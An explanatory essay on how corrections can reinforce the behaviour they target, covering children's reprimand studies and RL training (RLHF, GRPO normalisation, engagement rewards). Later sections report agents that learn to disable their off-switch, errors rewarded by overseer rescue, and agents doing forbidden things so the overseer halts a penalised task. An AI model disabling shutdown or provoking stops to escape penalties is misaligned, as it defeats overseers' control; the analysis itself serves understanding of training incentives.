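# When corrective feedback becomes a reward signal during model training

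## What does it mean for a correction to act as a reward?

Corrective feedback is any response by which an overseer tries to stop or change a behaviour, such as a reprimand, a refusal, a critique, or taking over the controls. The overseer may be a parent, a teacher, a user typing to a chatbot, or another program. The behaviour often becomes rarer after correction, but sometimes it becomes more frequent. In that case the correction has acted as a reward, whatever the overseer intended. Psychologists have studied this effect in people for decades. A newer question is whether it also occurs in machine learning systems, which change their behaviour according to numerical scores.

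Suppose a child throws toys, and each time a parent comes over, looks the child in the eye and scolds. Over the following weeks the child throws more. One explanation is that the parent was busy the rest of the time, and throwing was the quickest way to get a few seconds of attention. Therapists in a trial for young children with cerebral palsy guarded against something like this. *Modified constraint-induced movement therapy or bimanual occupational therapy* describes in its methods how they left thrown objects on the floor and ignored the throwing, so that the child got no response that might reinforce it.

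Suppose a chatbot gives instructions for household repairs and sometimes leaves out a step. Users notice, complain and ask again. The company trains the model further on records of these conversations, and the new version leaves out steps more often. The model has no busy parent to win back, so the explanation for the child does not carry over directly, but the complaints might still have caused the change in another way.

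### Reinforcers and punishers

Behaviour analysts, the psychologists who study how consequences shape behaviour, sort consequences by their effects. A reinforcer makes the behaviour it follows more frequent, and a punisher makes it less frequent. B. F. Skinner, who founded the field, wrote in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953) that "the only defining characteristic of a reinforcing stimulus is that it reinforces". His test was to observe how often the behaviour occurs, make the event depend on it, and see whether the frequency changes. Skinner thought that people who try to guess the answer in advance go by what works on themselves, and guess well only when they resemble the learner, so such guesses are a poor guide to how a rebuke affects a neural network.

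Positive reinforcement strengthens a behaviour by adding something, as when a dolphin gets a fish for a flip and flips again. Negative reinforcement strengthens a behaviour by taking away something unpleasant. *Operant Conditioning*, a chapter of an introductory psychology textbook, gives the example of a seat-belt alarm that beeps until the driver buckles up. Punishment weakens a behaviour, as when a child loses a favourite toy for hitting and then hits less. The word "negative" only means subtraction, as *Rethinking Negative Reinforcement in Zoo Animal Welfare* points out, and implies nothing about what the trainer intended. Many people mistake negative reinforcement for a kind of punishment because of that word.

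The textbook chapter lists scolding as a punishment, with the example of a student who texts in class. The same chapter advises parents to ignore a child during time-out, because their attention may reinforce the misbehaviour. Both passages can be right, for different children. Part of the confusion is that the literature defines "punishment" in two ways, which Colombo dos Santos and Carvalho Neto compare. One definition is based on the procedure, which is either adding something the learner would work to remove or removing something the learner would work to get. The other is based on the result, a drop in the behaviour. By the second definition, a scolding that leads to more throwing is not a punishment.

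Attention is only one of the ways a correction might reward behaviour. The May Institute, an American provider of autism services, describes a boy whose parent asks him to pick up his toys. He puts a few in the bin and throws the rest across the room. If the parent decides that he must be tired and lets him lie down, he learns that throwing toys gets him out of tidying. This is negative reinforcement, and an ordinary correction can have the same effect. A parent who sends the boy out of the room means it as a penalty, but it also ends the chore. Iwata (1987), in *Negative Reinforcement in Applied Behavior Analysis*, warned that time-out, though it may extinguish most behaviour that persists because of what it brings, may directly strengthen behaviour that persists because it ends something unwanted. A parent who knows only that the throwing increased cannot tell whether the eye contact or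 the break from tidying caused it. Clinicians separate the two with an experiment called a functional analysis, in which they vary the consequences and watch the behaviour.

### Reward in machine learning

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) acts, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts itself to get more reward. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called its policy. The policy is now usually a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the agent's behaviour by changing these weights.

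An agent that chased only the next reward would do badly at anything that takes several steps. Most algorithms therefore aim at the return, which is the sum of the rewards from a given step onward, with later rewards discounted:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an action brings an immediate penalty of −1 and a reward of +2 three steps later, with no other rewards in between. At γ = 0.9, the later reward counts for 0.9³ × 2, or about 1.46, so the return is +0.46 and the action is worthwhile despite the penalty. At γ = 0.5, the penalty is still −1, but the later reward counts for only 0.25, so the return is −0.75.

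Because the +2 arrives late, the algorithm has to determine which earlier actions to strengthen. This is the credit assignment problem. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) explain the idea with honey in *Social is special*. Eating honey is rewarding in itself. Opening the jar isn't, but the learner comes to value it because it leads to the honey. Any event that regularly comes before a reward can gain value this way, including a scolding.

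Many algorithms then make a comparison. They compute an action's advantage, which Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes as

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q is the expected return from taking action a in situation s and following the policy after that, and V is the expected return from following the policy all along. In words, the advantage tells whether an action is better or worse than the policy's average action in that situation, as *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) puts it. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. The sign of the return itself does not settle the matter. If an action leads to a return of −1 where the average is −3, its advantage is +2 and it becomes more frequent. An action with a return of +1 where the average is +2 becomes rarer.

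An engineer's "reward" is an input to a calculation, whereas a psychologist's "reinforcer" is whatever makes a behaviour more frequent. People use the words interchangeably, but a reward can be negative and still reinforce. If a penalty of −1 makes an action more frequent, it has reinforced that action by Skinner's test.

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model with a reward learned from people's judgements. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the core of RLHF as a model of human preferences that acts as the reward function.

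1. Developers train a language model on a large body of text, and then usually on examples of good answers.
2. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one.
3. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives every answer a score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches this step with the Bradley–Terry formula, by which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). A gap of one point means about 73%, and a gap of two points about 88%.
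4. The language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (often one by the name of PPO) shifts the weights towards higher scores. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model keeps the text from degenerating into whatever the reward model happens to overrate.
5. Developers test the result, and may collect new comparisons and go round again.

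Newer methods such as direct preference optimisation train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. In both versions, only the difference between answers counts. A person who finds two answers dreadful and marks the less dreadful one still pushes the model to favour it over the other.

### The reprimand and the number

In step 2, a person who thinks an answer is terrible clicks on the other one. A user of the finished product who types "No, you forgot to close the valve" is not part of any of the five steps. Their correction becomes part of the model's input, which may well improve the next answer. But it doesn't change the weights, so the model may make the same omission with the next customer who has a leaking tap.

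To a model, a reprimand is text or an event, and it changes the weights only through the training rule that scores it. In the standard formalism, which *Stochastic Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient Estimation* (2017) uses, the agent takes an action, observes the new state of its environment, and separately receives a single number as reward. A frown, a complaint or a hand on the steering wheel is part of the observation, and somebody has to decide what number goes with it. They can decide badly, and they can decide without noticing, for instance by choosing which records to train on.

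A correction can enter this kind of training in three ways. The simplest is as a score. The user presses a thumbs-down button, the developer turns the press into −1, and the algorithm usually makes the answer less likely, except when the alternatives scored even worse. This is probably what most people picture when they hear that a model learns from criticism.

A correction can also be an observation that has no score of its own but comes before later scores. Suppose the chatbot leaves out the step about the valve, the user complains, the chatbot supplies the missing step, and the user gives the conversation five stars. If that rating is the only score recorded, the algorithm may give credit to everything the chatbot did in the conversation, including the omission.

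A correction can also act as a reward when it counts as engagement. Companies often measure success by the number of replies, the length of a session, or how many users return. Suppose a company trains a model to increase the number of replies. If the model omits something and the user writes back to complain, the complaint counts as a reply and rewards the omission, just as a reply to a good joke would reward the joke.

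The user is sincere and annoyed in all of these cases. Whether the omissions become more common depends on how much reward the alternatives get. If users also give five stars to an answer that was complete the first time, forgetting the valve has no advantage, and with discounting it scores slightly worse because the stars come later. The omissions become more common when conversations with a mistake and a repair score higher than conversations without the mistake. That could happen if users barely notice a competent answer but feel grateful when a mistake is fixed, or if the metric is a count that ends up lower when the first answer is complete.

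### Where the comparison with people is weak

Ho and colleagues argue that people take praise and scolding mainly as information about the value of what they did, rather than as rewards to collect. For example, a mentor praises Allen for writing in short, clear sentences. Allen graduates and the mentor stops reading his work, but Allen goes on writing that way. A learner who wrote short sentences only for the praise would stop. On this account, most children who hear "stop throwing" take it as a message about throwing. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, by contrast, has no step for working out what the overseer meant. The language model may process the words of the complaint well, but the rule that updates its weights uses the numerical reward. In that respect, a reward-maximising program is more like a child who throws more after each scolding than like Allen.

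The language of attention-seeking fits models less well. The child may well want company, but the effect can occur in a model that wants nothing, as long as the actions that drew corrections received a higher calculated advantage than those that did not. Skinner explained even people's behaviour without appealing to wants. He wrote that a person need not notice what is reinforcing a behaviour and may never see the connection, although others find it obvious. A rise in a behaviour after correction is therefore no evidence of a motive.

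It may not even be evidence that the correction had any effect. The repair chatbot could have started skipping steps because the company was also training it to be brief, in which case the omissions caused the extra complaints rather than the reverse. Skinner addressed this sort of doubt by alternately supplying and withholding the suspected reinforcer to see whether the behaviour came and went with it.

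It is easier to find out what reinforces a model's behavior than what reinforces a child's. A parent has to learn by trial and can't start over with the same child, whereas a developer chose the reward, or at least the procedure that produced it, and can change it and train again from the same starting weights. It is harder to tell what a reward reinforces by inspecting it when the reward is a neural network fitted to thousands of people's choices, or a metric that another department picked for other reasons.

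## When do reprimands strengthen the behaviour they are meant to stop in people?

Clinicians can use a functional analysis to find out whether scolding is reinforcing a behaviour. Iwata and four colleagues published the procedure in 1982 (reprinted in 1994) for use with people who injured themselves. Before 1982, self-injury and aggression often seemed inexplicable, as Vollmer, Borrero and colleagues (2001) recall in *Identifying Possible Contingencies During Descriptive Analyses of Severe Behavior Disorders*. Treatments, including punishment, sometimes reduced these behaviours but did not show why the person engaged in them.

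### How a functional analysis works

According to Hanley, Jin and Vanselow (2014), the test requires an observer to measure the problem behaviour in at least two situations, one with the suspected cause conspicuously present and one without it. Iwata's version has four, which Iwata (2016) lays out in teaching slides.

| Condition | Before the behaviour | After the behaviour | What a high rate suggests |
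|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | The therapist ignores the person | The therapist attends to the person | Attention reinforces the behaviour |
| Demand | The therapist sets learning tasks | The tasks stop for a short time | Escape from tasks reinforces it |
| Alone | The person has no company and nothing to do | Nothing changes | The behaviour brings its own reward, such as a sensation |
| Play | The therapist gives toys and attention freely and asks for nothing | Nothing changes | None: this is the comparison |

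In the attention and demand conditions, the therapist first makes the person want something, then provides it when the problem behaviour occurs. The therapist ignores the person so that they want attention, or gives them a worksheet so that they want a break. Each condition with a therapist also has its own signal, so that the person can tell which consequence the behaviour will produce. Sessions usually last five or ten minutes, and the therapist runs each condition several times.

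Suppose a boy hits himself often in the attention condition and rarely in the play condition. He can get attention in both, but he has to hit himself for it only in the attention condition. If he hits himself because he is bored while the therapist ignores him, he should also do it in the alone condition, where he has even less to do. If he doesn't, the attention that follows the hitting is the best explanation left.

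Therapists often add a test condition in which they take away a favourite object and return it after the problem behaviour. *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory* (2018) includes results for Erica, who was destructive in that condition but hardly ever in the attention and play conditions. Her rates during tasks varied widely, so the researchers alternated phases of tasks and play until they could see a difference. They concluded that favourite objects and breaks from work reinforced her behaviour. Scolding Erica would probably not have made her more destructive, but sending her out of a lesson might have, because it would have given her a break from work.

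Watching a family at home gives weaker evidence. Suppose a mother attends to her son after 20% of his blows to his own head. Vollmer and colleagues point out that we can't tell whether the blows earn him attention without also counting how often she attends to him anyway. If she does so 20% of the time whatever he does, hitting himself gains him no extra attention. If she normally attends to him half of the time, he gets less attention when he hits himself.

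Vollmer and colleagues made this comparison for 11 people aged 3 to 24, watching through a one-way mirror while parents, teachers or care staff behaved as they normally would. Linda, 14, committed 105 of her 118 disruptive acts when the adult was paying her little attention, while Jesper, 3, committed none of his 36 at such times. Attention is therefore a likely reinforcer for Linda, but the observations don't prove it, because an adult may look away from a child for reasons that also make the child restless. In a functional analysis, the therapist removes that doubt by giving attention after every instance of the behaviour and at no other time. The design needs only a countable behaviour and controllable consequences, so it could in principle work on a language model too.

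### Is it the reprimand or the company?

In this literature, "attention" is a broad category. Vollmer and colleagues counted hugs, comforting words, physical restraint and reprimands all as attention. A parent therefore can't tell from a high rate of the behaviour in the attention condition whether reprimands in particular strengthen it or whether any attention would.

*On the reinforcing effects of the content of verbal attention* (Fisher and colleagues, 1996) describes a boy with autism and oppositional defiant disorder, a diagnosis for persistently hostile and disobedient children. A functional analysis had shown that verbal reprimands, such as "Don't hit me", kept his destructive behaviour going. A second analysis separated the effect of a reprimand's content from the effect of attention itself. The adult responded to the behaviour sometimes with a reprimand and sometimes with an unrelated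 remark, such as "It is sunny today". The boy was destructive more often when the response was a reprimand.

In both cases an adult spoke to the boy straight after he had misbehaved, so company alone can't explain the difference, though it is less clear what does. A reprimand refers to what the child has just done, and most adults put more feeling into one than into a remark about the weather. Either of these might have mattered to this boy, and another child might not care. For this boy, the reprimand strengthened the behaviour more than a neutral remark did, which rules out the idea that reprimands are at best a weaker form of friendly attention.

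Piazza and colleagues (1999), in *An evaluation of the properties of attention as reinforcement*, compared reprimands with praise in two people who were destructive because it brought them attention. Each person could choose between destructive and appropriate behaviour, and the researchers varied the kind of attention each behaviour brought. For one person, praise worked as a reinforcer only when reprimands were unavailable. For the other, the researchers found a kind of attention that could compete with reprimands. They used these results to design treatments that reduced the destructive behaviour and taught both people a better way to communicate.

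Piazza's participant could have earned praise by behaving well, but praise made little difference while reprimands were available. This complicates the usual explanation that a child who gets no kind attention settles for unkind attention, though that may be right for many children. A teacher who starts praising a child like Piazza's participant but keeps scolding as before may see no improvement and conclude that praise doesn't work, when the same praise might have worked if the scolding had stopped. Fisher's and Piazza's experiments involved three people in total, so they show that reprimands can reinforce behaviour more strongly than other attention, but not how often this happens.

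### "Sit down"

Teachers in ordinary schools produced a similar effect in the 1960s. *The Elimination of a Child's Disruptive Behaviour in the Classroom* (Baker, Moola and Willoughby, 1978) describes a study by Madsen, Becker and others of a class of first-graders, about six years old. The more often their teacher told them to sit down, the more they stood up.

*The cycle of criticism* (2010), a reader's notes on a 1971 textbook by Becker, Engelmann and Thomas, gives figures for a classroom experiment on reprimands. Observers checked the room every ten seconds and found about three children out of their seats at a time. The teachers said "sit down" about seven times in 20 minutes. When the researchers asked them to raise this to 27.5 times, the children stood up more. The children stood up less when the teachers cut back, and more when the teachers increased the commands again. Finally, the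 teachers praised children who were sitting and working, and the number out of their seats fell to about two.

Teachers say "sit down" to children who are standing, so commands and standing would be expected to go together in any classroom. Here the researchers set the number of commands, so the standing can't have caused the increase in commands. They raised the number twice, and standing increased both times. The experiment can't show whether each child stood up in order to hear the command. A teacher who says "sit down" more than once a minute is teaching less, and perhaps praising less, and some of the children may have wandered off for that reason.

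In *Production and Elimination of Disruptive Classroom Behavior by Systematically Varying Teacher's Behavior*, Thomas, Becker and Armstrong (1968) had a teacher vary approval (praise, smiles, friendly touches) and disapproval (reprimands, physical restraint) in a well-behaved class of 28 children, and observed ten of the children each day. Disruption increased each time the teacher stopped approving. It also increased when the teacher tripled the disapproval, most markedly in moving about and making noise. Part of the disruption evidently came from the missing praise rather than the added scolding. The study is still valuable evidence because the children had not been referred to a clinic.

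Baker and colleagues followed one eight-year-old boy in a Dublin class of 47. In six 20-minute sessions before the treatment, his teacher never showed approval when he was working, but she responded when he shouted out or left his seat. The researchers asked her to ignore his misbehaviour and praise him for sitting. On the first day she couldn't manage it, and shouted "sit down" whenever he stood up. His shouting and idling both increased in that session. From the second day she ignored the misbehaviour and praised him for working instead.

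His working rate rose from 16.8 to 46.2 an hour, and the number of times he was off task fell from 30 to 12 an hour. Aggression fell from 10.5 to 1.0 an hour and was gone when the observer returned three months later. Shouting fell from 19.8 to 13.8 an hour, but by the later visit it had risen to 21.0. The teacher's responses to it had also risen, from 3.6 to 7.8 an hour.

Baker and colleagues conclude that the scolding had been maintaining the disruption. This explanation fits their figures better for shouting than for aggression. Aggression fell more than any other behaviour, yet the teacher had responded to it only about once in two hours, so there was very little scolding to take away. The praise for working seems a likelier cause, since a boy who is busy writing has less time to kick other children. The teacher changed her praise and her scolding at the same time, and the study had only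 one observer, so nobody could check the counts.

### How common is it?

Hanley, Iwata and McCord (2003) reviewed the functional analyses in the research literature. Attention maintained the problem behaviour in 25.3% of cases and negative reinforcement, mostly escape from demands, in 34.2%. *Assessment and Treatment of Target Behavior Maintained by Social Avoidance* (Slocum, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2024) cites a review with a similar figure of 32% for negative reinforcement. On these numbers, a correction that gets somebody out of a task is at least as great a risk as one that gives them attention.

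Neither review reports how many people misbehave more when reprimanded. The 25.3% refers to attention in general, and the case of Fisher's boy showed that some kinds of attention are stronger reinforcers than others. The sample is also unusual, because researchers mostly carry out functional analyses on people with developmental disabilities whose behaviour is dangerous enough to need treatment, and journals tend to publish clear results over unclear ones. The figure therefore doesn't show that scolding backfires on one child in four.

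Some people misbehave to get rid of attention. Slocum and colleagues treated five autistic people aged 13 to 19 whose problem behaviours included aggression and self-injury. In the test condition, a therapist talked to the participant continuously, and for three of them also kept up physical contact, but stopped for 30 seconds whenever the behaviour occurred. In the comparison condition, the therapist left them alone. The researchers also timed how long each participant tolerated different interactions before the problem behaviour began, so that treatment could start with the kind they minded least. With treatment, the behaviour decreased in four of the five. A long telling-off is unlikely to reward such a person, but they may well find it rewarding when the adult gives up and walks away.

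Reprimands also often work as intended. *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance* (2018), a meta-analysis, pools experiments on what parents do when a child disobeys. It reports effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Reprimands raised compliance by d = 0.72 across three studies. The estimate from direct observation alone was nearly the same, 0.74, but it came from two studies and its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.60, so the true effect could be zero. Time-out raised observed compliance by 1.72 and ignoring raised it by 0.36. Praise had no reliable effect.

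How an adult delivers the reprimand also seems to matter. In *Back to Basics*, a review of about 50 sources on classroom management, Gable, Hester and colleagues (2009) report that quiet, private reprimands work better than loud ones in front of the class, and short ones better than long ones. This is roughly what one would expect if attention were the problem, since a quiet word takes less of the teacher's time and has no audience. Gable and colleagues also advise reminding the child what they should be doing, and warn that threats and nagging can increase defiance and other attempts to escape. A reprimand can therefore do harm even when the child doesn't want attention.

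The studies of parents and the studies of classrooms also measure different things. The parent studies measure compliance, which is whether a child does as the parent says, while the classroom studies count how often children misbehave over whole sessions. A child who sits down every time the teacher says so, but stands up every two minutes to hear the teacher say it again, would be fully compliant and still misbehave often.

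### Why adults go on scolding

Adults may keep using reprimands that make a behaviour worse because the behaviour tends to drop just after a reprimand. In *Descriptive Analyses of Caregiver Reprimands*, Sloman, Vollmer and colleagues (2005) observed five people with developmental disabilities and severe problem behaviour, together with their caregivers, at home or in a hospital unit. The problem behaviour was less frequent just after a reprimand than just before it.

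A caregiver who shouts "stop it" gets a moment's peace. Sloman and colleagues suggest that this pause may negatively reinforce the caregiver's shouting. Becker, Engelmann and Thomas make the same point about teachers in their textbook and call the result the criticism trap. The relief is immediate, but the increase in misbehaviour builds up over days and is easy to blame on something else.

The pause is also what one would expect if the reprimand were a reward. A child who throws toys to get his father's attention has no need to throw another while his father is telling him off. To the father this looks like obedience. However, Sloman and colleagues observed the reprimands without varying them. People tend to scold when behaviour is at its worst, so it might have died down by itself. The data are consistent with the caregiver's side of the trap but don't prove it, and they come from only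 five families.

Gable and colleagues describe a further complication, in which the student confronts the teacher and the teacher backs off. The student's defiance then removes something unpleasant, so the teacher and student can end up training each other.

### Treatments

Once a functional analysis has identified attention as the reinforcer, the obvious treatment is to stop supplying it, which behaviour analysts call extinction and teachers call planned ignoring. The behaviour often gets worse before it improves, a temporary increase called an extinction burst. *Guided Self-help Teletherapy for Behavioural Difficulties in Children with Epilepsy* describes a girl, AB, who kept calling to her mother from the sofa. When her mother stopped answering, AB went from calling to singing. Her mother kept ignoring her, and eventually the calling and singing stopped. Bursts or new aggression appear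 in roughly half of the cases where extinction is the only treatment.

A parent who gives in during the burst rewards the louder version of the behaviour. Gable and colleagues add that occasional lapses act as intermittent reinforcement and make the behaviour harder to get rid of later. Ignoring also does little when the reward comes from elsewhere, such as classmates' laughter, or when the child wanted to get out of the lesson. Nobody can responsibly ignore a child who is hitting his head against a wall.

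Differential reinforcement gives the child another way to earn the reward. The adult withholds attention after the problem behaviour and gives it after a better one, as the Dublin teacher did when she ignored the shouting and praised the work. Piazza's results show that this can fail if praise is a weaker reinforcer than the scolding it replaces. The adult then has to make sure the scolding really stops, or find a kind of attention the child likes better than praise. Adults may also be reluctant to praise. Baker and colleagues report that their teacher felt she should do so only "when really necessary".

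Functional communication training is a form of differential reinforcement in which the better behaviour is a request. The person learns to say, sign or press a button for the thing that the problem behaviour used to bring. *Long-term follow-up of telehealth-enabled behavioral treatment for challenging behaviors* describes how therapists coached the parents of boys with fragile X syndrome, a genetic condition that often causes intellectual disability. When attention was the reward, a session went roughly like this:

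1. The parent sits near the boy, with toys that he likes moderately well, and gives him attention for 30 seconds.
2. The parent gives a natural warning that the attention is about to end, such as "I have to cook dinner".
3. If there is time to go on playing, the parent says so, and prompts the boy to ask for it if he doesn't ask by himself.
4. If there is no more time, the parent tells him when they can play again and steers him towards the toys.

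The boy still gets his parent's company, and asking for it is much easier than throwing things. He also has to learn to wait, because his parent can't always come when he asks. If the requests stop working, the destructive behaviour can return, which is called resurgence. Erica's researchers were trying to reduce it. Treatments based on a functional analysis can produce very good measured results, as with Fisher's boy, whose destructive behaviour fell to near zero. They can also fail, as with Slocum's fifth participant.

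The adult can also give attention on a schedule, say every 30 seconds, whatever the person is doing. Behaviour analysts call this noncontingent reinforcement. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response-independent schedules*, cite a meta-analysis in which such schedules lowered problem behaviour by an average of about one and a half standard deviations (d = −1.58). That is a large effect, though studies that compare the same person under different conditions tend to give larger values of d than studies that compare groups. The figure also covers schedules of other reinforcers.

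Attention given on a schedule, regardless of what a child is doing, will sometimes arrive just after the child has done something wrong, but it seems to reinforce an old habit only rarely and briefly. Skinner reported in 1948 that pigeons fed at fixed times took up odd habits, such as turning in circles, and he thought the food had accidentally reinforced whatever each bird happened to be doing. Ingvarsson and Fernandez doubt his explanation. Later researchers who recorded the birds' movements more carefully found that most of them did much the same things, which resembled a pigeon's ordinary search for food. In many experiments, pigeons that had learned to peck a key for food pecked far less, often hardly at all, once food came whether or not they pecked. In a similar experiment with levers, only three of 20 students developed consistent superstitions.

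It is less certain why the schedule works. One reason is that a child who gets attention anyway gains nothing by misbehaving for it. Ingvarsson and Fernandez think the scheduled attention may also prompt other activity, which leaves less time for the problem behaviour.

*Comparing the Efficiency of Reprimands and Noncontingent Reinforcement in Reducing Disruptive Behavior*, a thesis, tested scheduled praise with three students in the classroom. A change in behaviour followed 95% of the praise statements and 27% of the reprimands, and all three students spent more time working. These percentages probably overstate the advantage of praise somewhat, because teachers reprimand a child who is already misbehaving, whereas scheduled praise can come at any moment. The teachers also spent more time on praise than they had on reprimands.

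## By what steps could a training algorithm strengthen the behaviour it corrects?

In the clinic and the classroom, attention or a break from work reinforced the behaviour. A training algorithm can give a model neither, so a correction strengthens an error only when the error earns more reward than the alternatives. That can happen in at least five ways. The overseer's help after an error may lead to more reward than an unaided attempt would earn. A mildly corrected response may score well compared with responses that were corrected more harshly. A reward for activity may count a complaint as activity. A correction that stops a run early may spare the model further penalties. A bonus for novelty or influence may reward the model for provoking any strong reaction.

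### Credit for the rescue

Suppose an agent can attempt a task alone, with a 0.6 chance of success and a reward of 1 if it succeeds. If it makes an obvious error instead, an overseer steps in and puts things right. The task then succeeds with probability 0.9, one step later. With a discount factor of 0.95, the average returns are:

acting alone: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

erring, then correction: 0.95 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.855

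The error's return is 0.255 higher than the unaided attempt's. If the agent currently errs half the time, its average return is 0.7275, so the error has an advantage of +0.1275 and the unaided attempt has an advantage of −0.1275. Training then makes the error more likely. A penalty applied at the moment of the error reverses this if it exceeds 0.255. If the penalty arrives with the correction, one step later, it has to exceed about 0.268 because the penalty is discounted too.

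The rescue must also come fairly soon. Without a penalty, the error still has a higher expected return than trying to do the task properly when the rescue takes seven steps, but not when it takes eight. The error also loses this advantage once the agent succeeds alone more than 85.5% of the time. Agents early in training are therefore most at risk, and the error may persist, because the more often an agent errs, the less practice it gets at doing the task properly.

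The algorithm determines whether the credit reaches the error. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses agents whose supervisor replaces some of their actions with others. Some common algorithms ignore the replacements, while others try, to varying degrees, to avoid replacements that lower the reward. By the same reasoning, an algorithm that adapts to replacements could learn to bring about those that raise the reward.

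The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) lists Q-learning among the algorithms that ignore replacements. Q-learning estimates the value of each action by assuming that the agent will act optimally afterwards and nobody will interfere. A related method, SARSA, has one version that makes this assumption and another that accounts for interference with later actions. Agents trained with the second version try to disable their off-switch.

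The algorithm can also reinforce an error if the training log pairs a success with the action the agent had chosen instead of the overseer's correction. A milder version of the problem arises when the learned values describe the agent and the overseer as a team. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) gives this explanation for a simulated car that headed for the edge of the road until a human took over.

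### The least bad answer

Many developers now train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a reward model or an automatic checker scores each one. The algorithm then computes

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

and applies the result to every token (a word or a piece of one) in the answer.

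Suppose the overseer reprimands all four answers in a group, three of them severely (−1) and one mildly (−0.2). The mean is −0.8 and the standard deviation is about 0.346, so the mildly reprimanded answer has an advantage of 0.6 / 0.346, or about +1.73. The other three get about −0.58 each. These figures use the formula in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), which divides the squared deviations by the number of answers. Software that divides by one fewer would give the mildly reprimanded answer +1.5. With either formula, the model becomes more likely to give an answer the overseer reprimanded.

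Developers usually want the mildly faulty answer strengthened in this case, because the group contained no good answer and this one was better than the rest. As the model improves, the same answer starts to score below the group's average. In a group with rewards of −1, −0.2, +1 and +1, the answer with −0.2 has an advantage of about −0.47. The method works as long as the model eventually produces good answers and a milder correction means a better answer.

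On hard tasks, a model may train for a long time before it produces good answers. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, trained a model to judge which of two solutions was correct, with rewards from −2 for a confident mistake to +1 for a confident right answer. In one case, the model preferred the wrong solution and got −1. The mean reward for its group of attempts was −1.125, so the mistake had an advantage of +0.125 (they don't divide by the standard deviation). In a representative batch from early in training, 18% of all attempts were failures with a positive advantage.

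Garg and colleagues stopped this by never letting the baseline fall below the score that separates right from wrong, so the mistake in the example gets −1. This changed the results only slightly. For models trained on coding problems, the share of mathematics problems solved at least once in 16 tries rose from 88.8% to 90.1%, while the share of coding problems fell from 87.8% to 87.2%. So the algorithm did reinforce failures, but most of the damage was evidently temporary, which would make sense if the least bad answer is often a step towards a good one.

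An annotator may also correct an answer more mildly for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as because it apologises. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse. If three answers get a reward of −1 and the fourth gets −0.99, the fourth still has an advantage of +1.73. Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) call this low-variance amplification in *MDP-GRPO*. They also point out the opposite problem, that four equally severe reprimands produce an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

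*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested removing the division. The answers became both better and more varied when the scores came from a reward model, which produces noisy, closely spaced scores. Removing the division made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise.

The division can reverse the effect of a penalty. Suppose the true chance of rain is 90%, and a model makes two forecasts, 90% and 99%. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. The 99% forecast scores 0.095 higher than the other when it rains and 2.30 lower when it stays dry. Without the division, this overconfident forecast has an average advantage of about −0.07, so training makes it rarer.

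With two answers, however, the division preserves only which one scored higher, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. The 99% forecast now gets +1 on nine days in ten and −1 on the tenth, an average of +0.8, because a large penalty counts no more than a small gain. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) derives this bias for GRPO in general and finds it in trained models, which became overconfident with the division and gave well-calibrated forecasts without it. This comes closer to a correction that backfires than the failures in *CoRPO* do, because the reward itself penalised the behaviour that training strengthened.

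Two further distortions depend on the difficulty of the question, though neither by itself turns a penalty into a reward. The algorithm penalises wrong answers to easy questions too little, according to *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026). Groups in which every answer is right drop out, so the remaining groups understate the model's accuracy and mistakes seem closer to normal. The division also gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. A small improvement counts about five times as much on a question that the model gets right 1% of the time as on one that it gets right half of the time, by the formula in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026).

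### Complaints in the activity count

When the reward is a count of activity, a correction can raise it without improving anything. Suppose the repair chatbot is rewarded for every message a user sends back. A complete answer brings 0.3 messages on average, mostly thanks. An answer that omits the step about the valve brings 1.5, because some users complain and then argue. The omission therefore earns 1.2 more on average, and an angrier user who writes three messages adds more to the reward than a polite user who writes one. The same problem could arise in ranking systems that count comments on a post.

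The effect depends on how long the company counts each user's messages. Suppose each user would normally send 20 more messages over the following month, and one omission in ten drives a user away for good. On average, an omission then prevents two messages and prompts 1.2, so training on the monthly count would make omissions rarer. An omission also stops raising the count if the company recognises complaints and subtracts them. These figures are invented, and a company would have to measure its own.

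### Escape from penalties

Developers often subtract a small amount from an agent's reward for every step, to encourage it to work quickly. Suppose the deduction is 0.1, the task has 20 steps left, and the agent has a 0.6 chance of a reward of 1 at the end. Ignoring discounting, the expected return from continuing is 0.6 − 2.0 = −1.4. If the agent does something forbidden and the overseer stops the task after one step, the return is −0.1. A penalty of 1 for the offence lowers this to −1.1, which is still higher than the return from continuing. The penalty would have to exceed 1.3 for continuing to give the higher return.

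This is negative reinforcement, as with the boy who threw his toys and got to lie down instead of tidying. A refusal can have the same effect if an agent asks for something the overseer has to turn down and the refusal ends the task. When six or fewer steps remain, the agent is better off finishing the task than being stopped, so it no longer gains from the offence.

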